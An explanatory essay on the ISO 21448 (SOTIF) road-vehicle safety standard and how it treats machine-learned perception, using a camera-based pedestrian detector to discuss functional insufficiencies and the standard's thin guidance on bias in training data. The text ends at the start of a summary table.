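# The SOTIF standard (ISO 21448), machine learning in road vehicles, and its missing rules on data collection

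## What is SOTIF, and how does it differ from protection against faults?

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard for road vehicles. It covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a car can misread the road ahead, or do exactly what its designers specified in a situation they never thought of. Safety against this kind of danger is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

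SOTIF has become more important with machine learning. For example, a car may have a forward-facing camera and software that looks for pedestrians in the images, and brake automatically if the software detects a person in its path. Engineers train this software on a large set of recorded images instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, so a weakness in the recordings can become a weakness in the braking. In 2019 ISO warned of bias and distortion in collected data but set no criteria for collecting it. Dataset practices came later in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

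### What ISO 26262 leaves open

ISO 26262, the older series of standards for car electronics, covers functional safety, which ISO (2022) describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they ask what the whole vehicle might do if a system malfunctioned. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved could still control it. From this analysis they derive safety goals, then design the system so that neither random hardware failures (such as a worn-out component) nor systematic failures (such as a programming error) violate those goals.

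Suppose the camera in the example fails and delivers black frames. A self-test can detect the missing picture, switch off emergency braking and warn the driver. ISO 26262 covers this kind of fault. Now suppose the camera delivers a sharp picture and the processor computes without error, but the software mistakes a road sign for a car. ISO includes nearly the same case in its definitions, without naming the sensor: an automated emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The self-test finds nothing because no component has failed, and the drivers behind have to react to a car that slows sharply for no visible reason.

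*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the gap to an implicit assumption in ISO 26262 that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. That assumption is tolerable for an airbag that fires on an accelerometer reading, but poor for a system that has to interpret a street. ISO makes the same point about ISO 26262 in its introduction to ISO 21448, and presents the two standards as complementary.

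The border between them is less clear than the two camera cases suggest. A detector that mistakes signs for cars could be seen as badly designed software, and ISO concedes that one could interpret such weaknesses as systematic faults. It treats them separately because the countermeasures differ. A programmer can find a bug by comparing the code with its specification, but a misread sign may not come from any line of code that departs from the specification. The consequences can still be identical, since unwanted braking endangers the car behind whether a short circuit or a misread sign caused it. Manufacturers therefore run both processes on the same product, and some of the hazard analysis serves both.

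### Definition and scope

SOTIF, in the 2022 definition, is the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies in the intended functionality or its implementation. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. The first is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omits it. The second is a limit of technical capability, such as the restricted range of a sensor. Either type has no effect until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it.

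ISO takes the meaning of "unreasonable" in this definition from ISO 26262, where it describes risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This gives no numerical limit, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend an acceptance criterion, for instance one accident per a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics.

The standard applies to functions that need a proper understanding of the situation around the vehicle and get it from complex sensors and processing algorithms. ISO specifically names emergency intervention systems and systems at levels 1 to 5 of driving automation, as defined by the engineering association SAE International. At level 1 the driver and the system share steering and speed control, and at level 2 the system does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system also watches the road, but a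 person must be ready to take over. At level 4 the system doesn't need that person within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is specified to work in, and at level 5 that domain has no limits. The standard covers the pedestrian detector because it is part of an emergency intervention system, however little of the ordinary driving the car can do by itself.

ISO 21448 does not cover several related dangers. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity threats. Hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from the beam of a lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), have their own standards. ISO 21448 also excludes functions with well-established and well-trusted methods of design and testing, such as airbags and stability control. It excludes deliberate abuse but covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so manufacturers have to consider,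 for example, a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free level 2 system steers. In its overview of which standard covers which danger, ISO explicitly assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

### Four areas of scenarios

Because no team can list everything that might happen on a road, the standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the system to hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that the system handles safely, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown ones that would turn out harmless. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) presents the scheme as a mental model and makes no further use of area 4. Areas 2 and 3 may be too large at the start of development, and the developers work to shrink both while area 1 grows.

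An example from the 2019 text shows how a scenario can move between areas. A detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for someone on foot. Until someone on the team thinks of skateboards or encounters one in testing, this scenario lies in area 3. It then moves to area 2, where it is just as dangerous but the team can address it. The countermeasure ISO describes is a separate braking system whose sensing and processing are independent of the detector. If that works, the scenario moves to area 1. The team could also restrict the function so that it no longer operates where the problem occurs.

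Area 3 is the hard one because nobody can inspect its contents. The 2019 overview sets the goal of minimising it "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". The 2022 wording appears firmer. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), a paper from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, reports that developers must assess the known scenarios explicitly and show by statistics-based testing that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. It also relays a caution that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not their likelihood or severity. A single hazardous scenario that occurs at every urban crossing can pose more risk than a hundred rare ones. Koopman and Widen see an underlying assumption that developers can make their specifications complete enough before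 the vehicle goes on the road.

The 2022 edition divides the work into nine clauses. The team specifies the function and its design (clause 5), identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria (6), and looks for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them (7). Where the risk is too high, it modifies the function or restricts its use (8) and updates the specification. It then defines a verification and validation strategy (9), which includes validation targets. These are values that support the claim that an acceptance criterion is met, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. The team evaluates the known scenarios (10) and the unknown ones (11), and decides whether the evidence justifies release (12). If it does not, the work returns to clause 8. Before release, the team must also define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field (13), because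 it may discover new hazards later, and traffic rules or surroundings may change.

### How to read an ISO document

The SOTIF text has existed as three kinds of document with different standing. The first was a publicly available specification (PAS), dated January 2019. ISO uses a PAS to meet an urgent market need before reaching the full consensus that an International Standard requires. A PAS can last at most six years, after which ISO must convert or withdraw it. The 2019 PAS concentrated on emergency intervention and on levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, though additional measures might be necessary.

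The second was a draft International Standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) went to the national standards bodies for a vote from 20 January to 14 April 2021. Under the current procedures of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2026), such a draft passes if two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantial issue, and it does not require unanimity. If the committee makes technical changes after the vote, the text normally goes to another ballot.

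An ISO draft carries a warning on its cover that it may change before publication, and the SOTIF draft did change. It used "performance limitation" where the published standard uses "performance insufficiency", and its overview of dangers lacked the standard's separate entry for algorithms based on artificial intelligence. The draft is good evidence of what the committee was considering in 2021, but weak evidence of what the standard now requires.

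The International Standard followed in June 2022 and replaced the PAS. According to its foreword, the committee extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added the clause on the operation phase. ISO's catalogue lists *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) as due for revision, and the project for the next version entered the working-draft stage, an early one, on 3 July 2026. The project's stated scope is so far the same as in 2022.

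These documents contain both normative text, which a company must follow to claim conformity, and informative text, which only gives guidance. The 2019 PAS has unusually little normative text, only the eight short statements of objectives at the head of clauses 5 to 12. Everything else is informative, including all the methods and annexes. A company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them, and it may choose methods other than those ISO describes. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe a similar rule for the 2022 edition, under which a company must achieve the objectives of the clauses and document the proof in work products, the reports and records that each clause names. The annexes remain informative.

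This matters for machine learning because ISO put its dedicated guidance on the subject in an annex, both in the PAS ("Implications for off-line training") and in the 2021 draft ("Implications for machine learning"). An assessor may well ask why a company ignored that guidance, but the company can still conform if its argument that it meets the objectives holds without it.

### Why data fix the behaviour of a learned function

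In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component. This white paper, by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, among others, concentrates on off-line supervised learning, in which the learning ends before the system enters service. The pedestrian detector uses this type of learning.

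Its development begins with recorded images. Annotators label them with the answers that the model is to learn, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The result is a set of pairs (*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is an image and *u*ᵢ its annotation. The model is a function *h*_θ that turns an image into a proposed set of boxes, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, of which a neural network can have millions. A loss function *L* measures how far a proposal is from the annotation. Training means searching for values of θ that make the average loss over the *n* training images small:

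(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *u*ᵢ)

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. Only the training data enter the sum above. Developers use the validation data to compare versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. They leave the test data untouched until the end, then use them to estimate how the chosen model performs on images that influenced neither its training nor its selection. In ISO 21448, "validation" has a much broader meaning, namely assurance, based on examination and tests, that the function will meet its acceptance criteria.

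The result depends on the data and also on the type of model, the loss function and the search procedure, which the developers choose. Delseny and colleagues attribute one kind of error to the type of model and another to the search. A third kind, estimation error, arises because the training set is only a sample of the inputs that the system could meet. A better search procedure does not remove this error, because the search uses only the sample.

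The specification for such a system may still require the car to brake for pedestrians, and ordinary code may set the braking force. But the model learns what counts as a pedestrian from the training images and the boxes annotators draw on them. If the annotators leave people on skateboards unmarked, training pushes the model towards treating them as background, whatever the specification requires.

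## How does the standard treat a learned function that misreads the road?

ISO 21448 classes both a detector that overlooks a pedestrian and a sensor whose range is too short as functional insufficiencies. Its definitions contain no separate category for machine learning. The two editions introduce the subject differently, however, and a weakness in the training data is not easy to classify as a functional insufficiency.

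### From "comprehend" to "perceive"

In 2019 ISO gave two examples of limitations that can make a fault-free system dangerous. The first was the inability of a function to "correctly comprehend the situation and operate safely", and ISO added that this included functions that use machine learning. The second was insufficient robustness against variations in the sensor input or the environment. The first example covers both a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian and one that detects her but wrongly predicts that she will wait at the kerb.

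ISO (2022) separates three cases: the function may be unable to perceive the environment correctly, it may lack robustness, or the decision-making algorithm may do something unexpected. Under robustness, the standard now also mentions the rules of thumb used in fusion, the step that combines the outputs of several sensors. The 2021 ISO draft already listed the three cases, with the remark that the list "also applies" to machine learning. The published standard describes the factors as relevant "in particular" to machine learning, and its overview table has a separate row for AI-based algorithms.

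Because of this row, a manufacturer can no longer argue that no standard covers the errors of a neural network. The row creates no new duty, since another row of the same table already assigns functional insufficiencies of every kind to ISO 21448, and the table is in the introduction, which sets no requirements. The scope of the standard still depends on the need to understand the situation.

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), working at the supplier Valeo and at Volkswagen, criticised the 2019 version in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*. They found its treatment of machine learning very general, short on technical depth and limited to systems that a driver supervises. The 2022 edition is no longer limited to driver-supervised systems, but its new introductory wording does little to address the other two complaints and does not mention data.

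### From a triggering condition to harm

The cause-and-effect model in the 2022 definitions is easiest to follow through an example. A car with the camera-based pedestrian detector is driving at dusk when a person pushing a bicycle crosses ahead of it.

The chain starts with a triggering condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that the triggering condition for a missed detection includes the missed object and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. Here, it includes the person, the bicycle that hides part of her outline, and the poor light. The standard allows for several conditions that build up gradually, as fading light does.

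The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency of an element, which is a part of the system's hardware or software. Here the element is the detector, and its insufficiency is that it finds people with bicycles too rarely in poor light. It draws no box around the person, and ISO calls this wrong output an output insufficiency.

When a detector misses a person, nothing dangerous has happened yet. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with lidar, warns against judging a scenario by the detector's result alone, because tracking, fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and the car's behaviour. The same applies to cameras, where a tracker that uses earlier images of the person may bridge a short gap in detection.

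If nothing else in the vehicle compensates for it, the output insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and the car does not brake. This behaviour creates the hazard, which is a potential source of harm. The hazard becomes a hazardous event when the surroundings allow harm to follow, in this case because the person is in the car's path. Harm still depends on whether anyone regains control in time, since the driver may brake or the person may jump back. ISO treats the surroundings and the lack of control as factors contributing to the harm, not as its source, so an attentive driver lowers the risk but does not correct the detector's insufficiency.

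ISO adds a second branch for drivers who misuse the system. In its example, a level 2 highway assistant steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive, and the camera that should detect the inattention fails. For harm to occur, two insufficiencies in different parts of the system must be active in the same scenario, each with its own triggering condition.

### With and without a radar

The car's design determines whether the missed detection leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the camera is the only sensor that can start the braking, the detector has what ISO calls a single-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that leads to hazardous behaviour without a contribution from any other element.

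If the car also has a radar that can detect the person independently and start braking by itself, the detector is no better than before, but its insufficiency becomes a multiple-point one. The car now fails to brake only if another element also falls short, such as when the radar loses the person's weak echo beside a parked van. Both failures can share a cause, so the engineers cannot simply multiply two small probabilities. They have to check whether the conditions that defeat the camera also tend to defeat the radar.

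Whether an extra sensor compensates for the camera's errors depends on the fusion rule. If the car brakes only when camera and radar both report an obstacle, the radar cannot compensate for a pedestrian the camera misses, and the camera's insufficiency remains single-point. The same rule does prevent false braking when the camera mistakes a road sign for a car and the radar reports no obstacle. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the radar compensates for the missed pedestrian but no longer prevents the false braking. A team therefore has to classify the insufficiency separately for each hazardous behaviour.

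### How long a detector can be wrong

A camera delivers many images per second, and a detector may miss a person in one image and find her in the next. Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, and Kuwajima, of the supplier DENSO, argue that the ISO model lacks the concepts to describe this. Their refinement, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), replaces the single wrong output with a sequence of errors. Missing the person in one image may briefly interrupt the braking, which harder braking afterwards can make up for, but persistent misses can make a collision unavoidable.

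Czarnecki and Kuwajima work this out for a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The vehicle is 117.5 m away and the car should stop 5 m short of it. At any moment the car needs the deceleration

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − 5))

where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *d* the distance to the vehicle in metres. At the start this gives a gentle 1 m/s². Each interruption of the braking leaves the car faster and closer than planned, so *a* rises towards the assumed limit of 8 m/s².

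They then inserted interruptions of different lengths into the model. Interruptions totaling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, however badly timed. Above 2.76 seconds in total, the impact speed can exceed 7.8 m/s, which they class as severity S2 (severe and life-threatening injuries). The impact speed also depends on timing. Two interruptions totaling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, as did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

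These figures do not apply to the person with the bicycle, because the severity classes describe belted people inside the car and a pedestrian may appear much closer than 117 m. At 15 m/s and with the same braking limit, a car needs about 14 m to stop. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, if someone steps out 20 m ahead, the detector can miss them for about 0.4 seconds before the car can no longer stop in time. The method still applies, and it turns a vague demand for a reliable detector into a limit on how often errors of a given duration may occur.

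To set that limit, Czarnecki and Kuwajima split the probability of the dangerous combination into two factors:

P(*H*, *C*) = P(*H* | *C*) · P(*C*)

*H* is the hazardous behaviour and *C* is the set of conditions under which it can lead to harm. If *C* is rare, the formula allows a higher failure rate under those conditions. ISO limited this reasoning in 2019 by stating that a low average probability does not make a response acceptable if the system fails systematically in a particular scenario, for example if one roadside structure always makes the car brake too hard. The same rule would seem to cover a detector that missed every person with a bicycle at dusk, even if such people were rare in the traffic statistics.

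STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the sensor input and whether they affect the consequences of an error. The presence of an obstacle affects both, road friction affects only the consequences, and the colour of an obstacle affects only the camera image. This sorting helps in planning data collection, because an analysis that starts from possible accidents gives no reason to vary the colour of people's coats, even though a detector may depend on it.

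### What lies behind the insufficiency

STEAM refines the part of the ISO chain that follows the detector's error. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2023) work on the part before it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* defines a "safety concern" as the source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network, the type of model that most such detectors use. In one example, a car meets an unfamiliar road sign that requires it to stop. The sign is the triggering condition, the safety concern is the lack of similar signs in the training data, and the output insufficiency is the network's failure to recognise the sign. If the network confuses the sign with another that also requires a stop, the car still stops and no hazardous behaviour follows.

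They list fourteen concerns in four groups, according to whether the source lies in the open world around the car, in the data and their preparation, in the nature of neural networks, or in the way developers analyse and evaluate them. The data group contains four concerns:

- leakage, where nearly identical images end up in both the training and the test data and make the network look better than it is;
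- poor labels;
- biases, for example because wheelchair users are rarer than walking pedestrians in the recordings;
- domain mismatch, where the recordings come from a different region or a different type of camera than the car will use.

Recordings that simply miss part of the operational design domain fall under the open-world group instead, because no finite set of recordings can cover everything on the road.

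The extra step in an already long chain is useful because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, the same wrong output can have very different sources, and each may need its own remedy. The detector may overlook the person with the bicycle because the recordings contain too few images taken at dusk, because annotators labelled such people inconsistently, or because small changes in the image disrupt the network's output even though it was trained on many similar people. Nobody can tell from the missing bounding box alone which of these is the cause. More recordings at dusk would help in the first case but might do little in the other two.

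### Where a gap in the training data belongs

Suppose the recordings contain almost nobody pushing a bicycle at dusk. This gap could be classified in three ways using ISO's terms, and there is an argument for each.

The standard could treat the misreading as an insufficiency of specification. ISO uses "specification" broadly, to include requirements that a team derives from its analyses and keeps in a database, even if the company would not call them "the specification". A requirement for the dataset seems to qualify. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which an automated car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden behind other objects, and traces the failure to a specification that never mentions hidden areas. The remedy begins with the specification, and one result is a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

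It could also be a performance insufficiency. In explaining why an emergency braking system misreads a road sign, ISO gives low perception accuracy and misclassification by the algorithm as examples. Czarnecki and Kuwajima likewise classify a detection rate that is too low as a performance insufficiency, while they count a poorly chosen detection range that is too short for the intended roads as an insufficiency of specification. By this reading, the detector has a performance insufficiency whatever caused the low rate.

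The misreading could also be a systematic fault, an error that someone made during development. The 2019 annex on off-line training states that machine learning training "has the potential to introduce systematic faults", a term from ISO 26262. The 2022 introduction, however, distinguishes functional insufficiencies from such faults.

The two statements are compatible if one distinguishes the training process from the trained model. Suppose the requirement does mention people with bicycles at dusk and the recording team films hundreds of them, but a faulty script then discards every dark image. The script has a systematic fault because it departs from its specification, and a programmer can find the bug by ordinary means. The resulting detector has a performance insufficiency. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) supports this distinction, arguing that established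 methods for safe software may suit the platforms that train and run a model but are poorly suited to preventing or finding errors caused by insufficiencies within the trained model. BSI, the British standards body, makes a similar division in a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800. The example covers errors caused by insufficiencies of the learned component and leaves hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform to other work.

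A data gap is best seen as a cause of the problems that ISO categorizes, and the right label depends on how the gap arose. If nobody asked for images of people with bicycles at dusk, the specification is insufficient. If someone asked for them but the data pipeline lost them, the pipeline has a systematic fault. If the images are there and the detector still misses such people, the cause is the model, its training or the difficulty of the task. In all three cases the detector also has a performance insufficiency, so one missed pedestrian can carry two labels. ISO seems to expect this. According to *Introducing The ML FMEA*, which describes a failure analysis method from the self-driving truck developer Torc, ISO 21448 directs teams to look for potential insufficiencies in both the "specification of machine learning" and the "measurement data for machine learning".

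The specification label could fit any detector error, because every specification of a detector is incomplete at some level of detail. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody can specify a road scene down to the pixels, and that a team states much of what it wants from a network only implicitly, through the data. The label helps only where someone could have named the missing condition in writing, such as "person pushing a bicycle at dusk".

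Other writers sort the causes by whether a team can change them. Sämann and colleagues borrow the terms nature and nurture. Neural networks inherit some weaknesses from their basic principles and acquire others from choices made in development, including the specification of the dataset. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) uses the same terms and says that better data or training can often resolve the acquired weaknesses, while the inherited ones are harder to remove. This is a reason to doubt that more recordings will fix every error.

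The choice of label can also decide whether anyone examines the data. ISO 26262 gives the more serious hazards a safety integrity level from A to D and rates the rest QM, for ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), reports that companies often exclude QM-rated AI components from rigorous safety evaluation. The paper examines a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Learned perception helps to decide whether a road is suitable, so an error can make hands-free driving available where drivers need to steer. ISO 26262 rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible, but the SOTIF analysis found that severe injuries were possible and that the risk needed further assessment. The paper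 then assumes, for the sake of the example, that the risk is too high, and traces how a hidden learning problem could contribute. The example therefore shows how the two analyses can differ, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### Countermeasures

Clause 8 covers what a team should change once it has found an unacceptable risk. The 2022 edition groups the measures under system modification, functional restriction, handing over authority and dealing with foreseeable misuse. ISO described these kinds of measures in some detail in 2019.

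System modification includes better or differently placed sensors, a second type of sensor, better algorithms, and a way for the system to detect that it has left the conditions it can handle. In one of ISO's examples, some towns paint a picture of a running child on the road to slow drivers down, and a camera may mistake it for a real child. A radar, or an analysis of how the image moves as the car approaches, can prevent the car from braking for the picture. In the case of the person with the bicycle, the obvious modification is the radar that can start braking by itself.

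Functional restriction means that the system does less in difficult conditions. When low sun blinds the camera, for instance, the system may continue with reduced authority and rely on radar and other sensors. This works well against unwanted braking, because a car that is allowed to brake only gently does less harm when it brakes unnecessarily. It does not help a pedestrian whom the detector misses. Switching the function off at dusk would eliminate the detector's errors, but the function would also stop preventing collisions, and the manufacturer would have to decide whether that was worthwhile.

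Handing over to the driver works only when the system can detect that something is wrong. In ISO's example, a snowstorm blinds all the sensors, and the system detects this and prompts the driver to take control. When the detector misses a person in a seemingly clear image, nothing triggers a warning. ISO recognized this difficulty in 2019, when it asked designers to consider wrong outputs that a subsystem reports with high confidence. With emergency braking, there is also little to hand over because the driver is already driving. At best, the car can warn the driver that the function is unreliable in poor light.

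All these measures act on the car, and no entry in the 2019 list mentions training data. A team may still record more people with bicycles at dusk, retrain the detector and report the result as an "algorithmic improvement", which is on the list. But ISO does not say there how the team should choose the new recordings or when it has enough. Similarly, in the Qualcomm example, Abbaspour and colleagues traced the hazard to a learning problem but derived a requirement for diverse sensing to keep the function within its permitted roads.

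There are good reasons to modify the car. Sämann and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that reduce the network's weaknesses from mechanisms that stop its errors from becoming vehicle failures. An independent radar is the second kind. It can protect against errors whose source nobody has found, but it doesn't fill the gap in the data. If the manufacturer later reuses the detector in a cheaper car without the radar, the insufficiency becomes single-point again, and the team can know this only if someone recorded why the radar was there.

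## What does the standard say about bias and distortion in collected data?

The countermeasures that ISO listed in 2019 all act on the car, but the same document ends with an annex about training learned functions. Annex G, "Implications for off-line training", takes up two pages, including a diagram. Like the other annexes, it is only informative. The 2022 edition covers the subject at greater length in Annex D.2.

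### The warning of 2019

ISO begins the annex by observing that autonomous vehicles typically use machine learning, especially to detect and classify objects. It says that training can be critical to the vehicle's safe operation, and that this "can lead to the need" for a data collection and learning system that follows safety standards, with attention to hazards "such as unintended bias or distortion in the collected data".

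This wording is weak even for guidance. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. The sentence implies that some projects may not need such a process, but gives no test for recognising them. Without contradicting the sentence, a manufacturer could decide that its pedestrian detector needs no such process because a radar can also start the braking.

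ISO doesn't name the safety standards either. ISO 26262 is the obvious candidate, since the next paragraph of the annex refers to it, but its V-model, which pairs design steps with test steps, has no step for building a dataset. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) argues that adding one is "crucial", using as its example LaneNet, a neural network that finds road lanes in images. In the added step, the team acquires and annotates images to produce a dataset in the usual three parts. The paper offers this recommendation as an opinion, not as something it found in either standard.

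The annex defines neither bias nor distortion. Bias plausibly means a systematic difference between the data and the conditions in which the function will operate. For example, data recorded only during office hours in summer would contain almost no dusk. Distortion plausibly means that the data misrepresent a recorded scene. Image compression may blur a dark coat into the background, or annotators may mark a person but leave out the half of her that is behind a bicycle. Recording at other hours would help to fill the gap at dusk but would not correct the compression errors.

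The word "unintended" also leaves room for deliberate statistical bias. A team may seek out rare and dangerous situations, so that people pushing bicycles at dusk are a hundred times as common in its training data as in traffic. The standard contains no advice on how far to take this.

Biased data is a "hazard" only in a loose sense. In the SOTIF model, a hazard comes from the vehicle's behaviour, and an unbalanced set of images is at most a cause of that behaviour. Engineers can rate how severe a failure to brake would be and how well the people involved could control it. They can't rate a set of recordings in the same way without first working out which errors it might lead to.

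### Where the warning comes from

ISO's source for the sentence is *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* by Koopman and Wagner (2017), a seven-page article in a magazine of the engineering association IEEE. The article is the only research the annex cites, and ISO cites it again later when warning that a system may learn from coincidences in its data.

Koopman and Wagner write about fully autonomous vehicles, covering learning from data, hardware faults, cooperation with human drivers, and regulation. They list "validating inductive learning in the face of novel environmental inputs" among the significant open challenges. Inductive learning means deriving a general rule from examples, as the pedestrian detector does, and the challenge is to show that the rule still works on inputs unlike the examples. They suspect, though, that the biggest challenge may be to combine the safety concerns of many technical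 specialties in one design and deployment process.

This origin may explain why ISO opens the annex with autonomous vehicles, although the 2019 document concentrates on emergency intervention and driver-supervised systems. The difference matters little for the pedestrian detector, which learns from images in the same way whether or not a driver watches the road. ISO also took its warning from researchers who regarded the underlying problem as unsolved, which is one reason not to expect rules alongside it.

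### From recording to trained detector

The diagram in the annex has two rows of steps. The upper row begins with a training database built from three sources: structured tests (for example, on a test track), simulation, and random data collection on the road. ISO doesn't discuss their strengths, which clearly differ. On a track, a team can have someone push a bicycle across at dusk as often as it likes, but with few people and in one place. A simulator can vary coats and light endlessly, but its images may not look like those from the real camera. Driving on the road captures real people in real streets, but rarely captures unusual situations. The annex doesn't specify how much of the data should come from each source.

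Annotators then mark the features the model is to learn. ISO's examples are road boundaries, cars, motorcycles and emergency vehicles. People typically do this by hand, so ISO adds that "there can be a check of the annotations", which the diagram shows as a loop.

After training, the team runs the model on the training data and applies pass/fail criteria, for example acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. A false positive of the pedestrian detector is a box where nobody stands. Its false-negative rate is

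missed pedestrians / (missed pedestrians + detected pedestrians)

ISO calls this step self-verification. If the model fails, the team can collect more data, change the training, or do both, and start again.

The lower row contains a second database, which the team collects and annotates separately. The team checks whether the trained system responds to these data "in a safe manner", a step that ISO calls cross-verification. The team selects suitable pass/fail criteria before it accepts the trained parameters.

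ISO also suggests that a team may treat some of these steps as software tools. ISO 26262 has rules for qualifying a tool whose wrong output could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. These rules suit a program that stores annotations, and would suit the faulty script in the earlier example, which discards every dark image. They help less when every tool works but the crew never drives at dusk. ISO allows for this by noting that off-line training can involve several steps and tools and "can need additional attention".

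### Why good results on the training data prove little

Self-verification is a sensible first check, because a detector that does badly on the images it learned from has a problem. Perhaps the search for parameters went wrong, or the annotators contradicted one another. But the check cannot expose gaps in the training data. If the data contain nobody pushing a bicycle at dusk, self-verification doesn't test the detector on such a person, and the detector passes. In the diagram, the team collects more data only after a failure, so it never collects the missing images.

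ISO also cautions that it is difficult to ensure that the system has learned the essential characteristics of the training data instead of "coincidental correlations". Koopman describes an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. A team wants its car to learn to avoid pedestrians, so it has people in orange safety shirts stand around while the car drives. The system may learn to recognise hands, arms and legs, or it may learn to recognise an orange shirt. The model consists of numbers, so nobody can easily tell which by looking inside it.

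On the team's own images, a detector of shirts and a detector of people give identical answers, so nothing in the training data favours detecting people over detecting shirts. The shirt detector also passes self-verification without error. Koopman's case is a thought experiment, but a plausible one for the structured tests in ISO's diagram, where the "pedestrians" may well be employees in safety clothing.

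ISO addresses this problem with the separate database, which works if the coincidence is absent from the new data. Let *q* be the share of pedestrians in the second database who wear no orange. The shirt detector misses exactly these people, so its false-negative rate is *q*. If the test allows a false-negative rate of up to 2%, the team discovers the mistake only when *q* is above 2%. Ordinary street recordings would easily exceed that threshold. Images from a second session on the same track with the same staff would also count as separately collected, but *q* would be zero and the team would miss the mistake.

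ISO calls the separate database "one approach" and does not specify whether the crew, the town, the season, the camera or all of them must differ. Still, the idea is stricter than the common practice of recording one large dataset and splitting it into parts for training and testing. Random splitting carries any coincidental pattern in the recordings into every part. With video, it can also put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets, which is the leakage that the Bosch researchers list among their safety concerns. A separate recording avoids this leakage and gives the team a chance to discover the coincidental patterns.

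### Looking for bias in the process

ISO writes that verification and validation can uncover many problems with training, but it also recommends a process failure modes and effects analysis (PFMEA), a technique from manufacturing. Engineers go through a production process step by step and ask how each step could go wrong, how that would affect the product, what could cause the error, and what would prevent or reveal it. They usually rank the possible failures and deal with the worst ones first.

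In Annex G, the product is the trained detector and the process is the off-line training. Unlike testing, the analysis doesn't have to wait for a wrong output. An analyst can see from the recording schedule that every shift ends at five o'clock and ask how this affects the detection of people crossing the road at dusk. Torc's failure analysis method, from the previous section, applies the same kind of reasoning to machine learning.

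ISO wants the analysis to "eliminate possible sources of bias and limitation" and gives examples of what to consider. They concern the coverage and diversity of:

- vehicles and drivers, in data collection;
- routes and driving conditions, in data collection;
- structured tests, in data collection;
- annotation;
- the check of the annotations.

Some entries are clear. For example, a team that records only on wide suburban roads has poor coverage of routes. Other entries are ambiguous. "Vehicles and drivers" could refer to the recording cars and the employees who drive them, or to the traffic around them. The diversity of an annotation check might mean that different people check the same box, but ISO does not explain it. The list omits simulation, although the diagram includes it as a source of data, and it omits pedestrians unless "driving conditions" covers them. A team can add both, since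 ISO offers the entries only as examples.

ISO writes that "it is recommended" that such techniques "can be used", which mixes a recommendation with a possibility. This is still the firmest advice in the annex, and considerably firmer than the sentence about bias and distortion.

### What ISO left to the developer

The annex lists most of the ways a dataset can go wrong, but it gives no value or rule that a developer or outside assessor could use to decide whether a particular dataset is good enough.

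| Subject | What Annex G contains | What a team has to settle itself |
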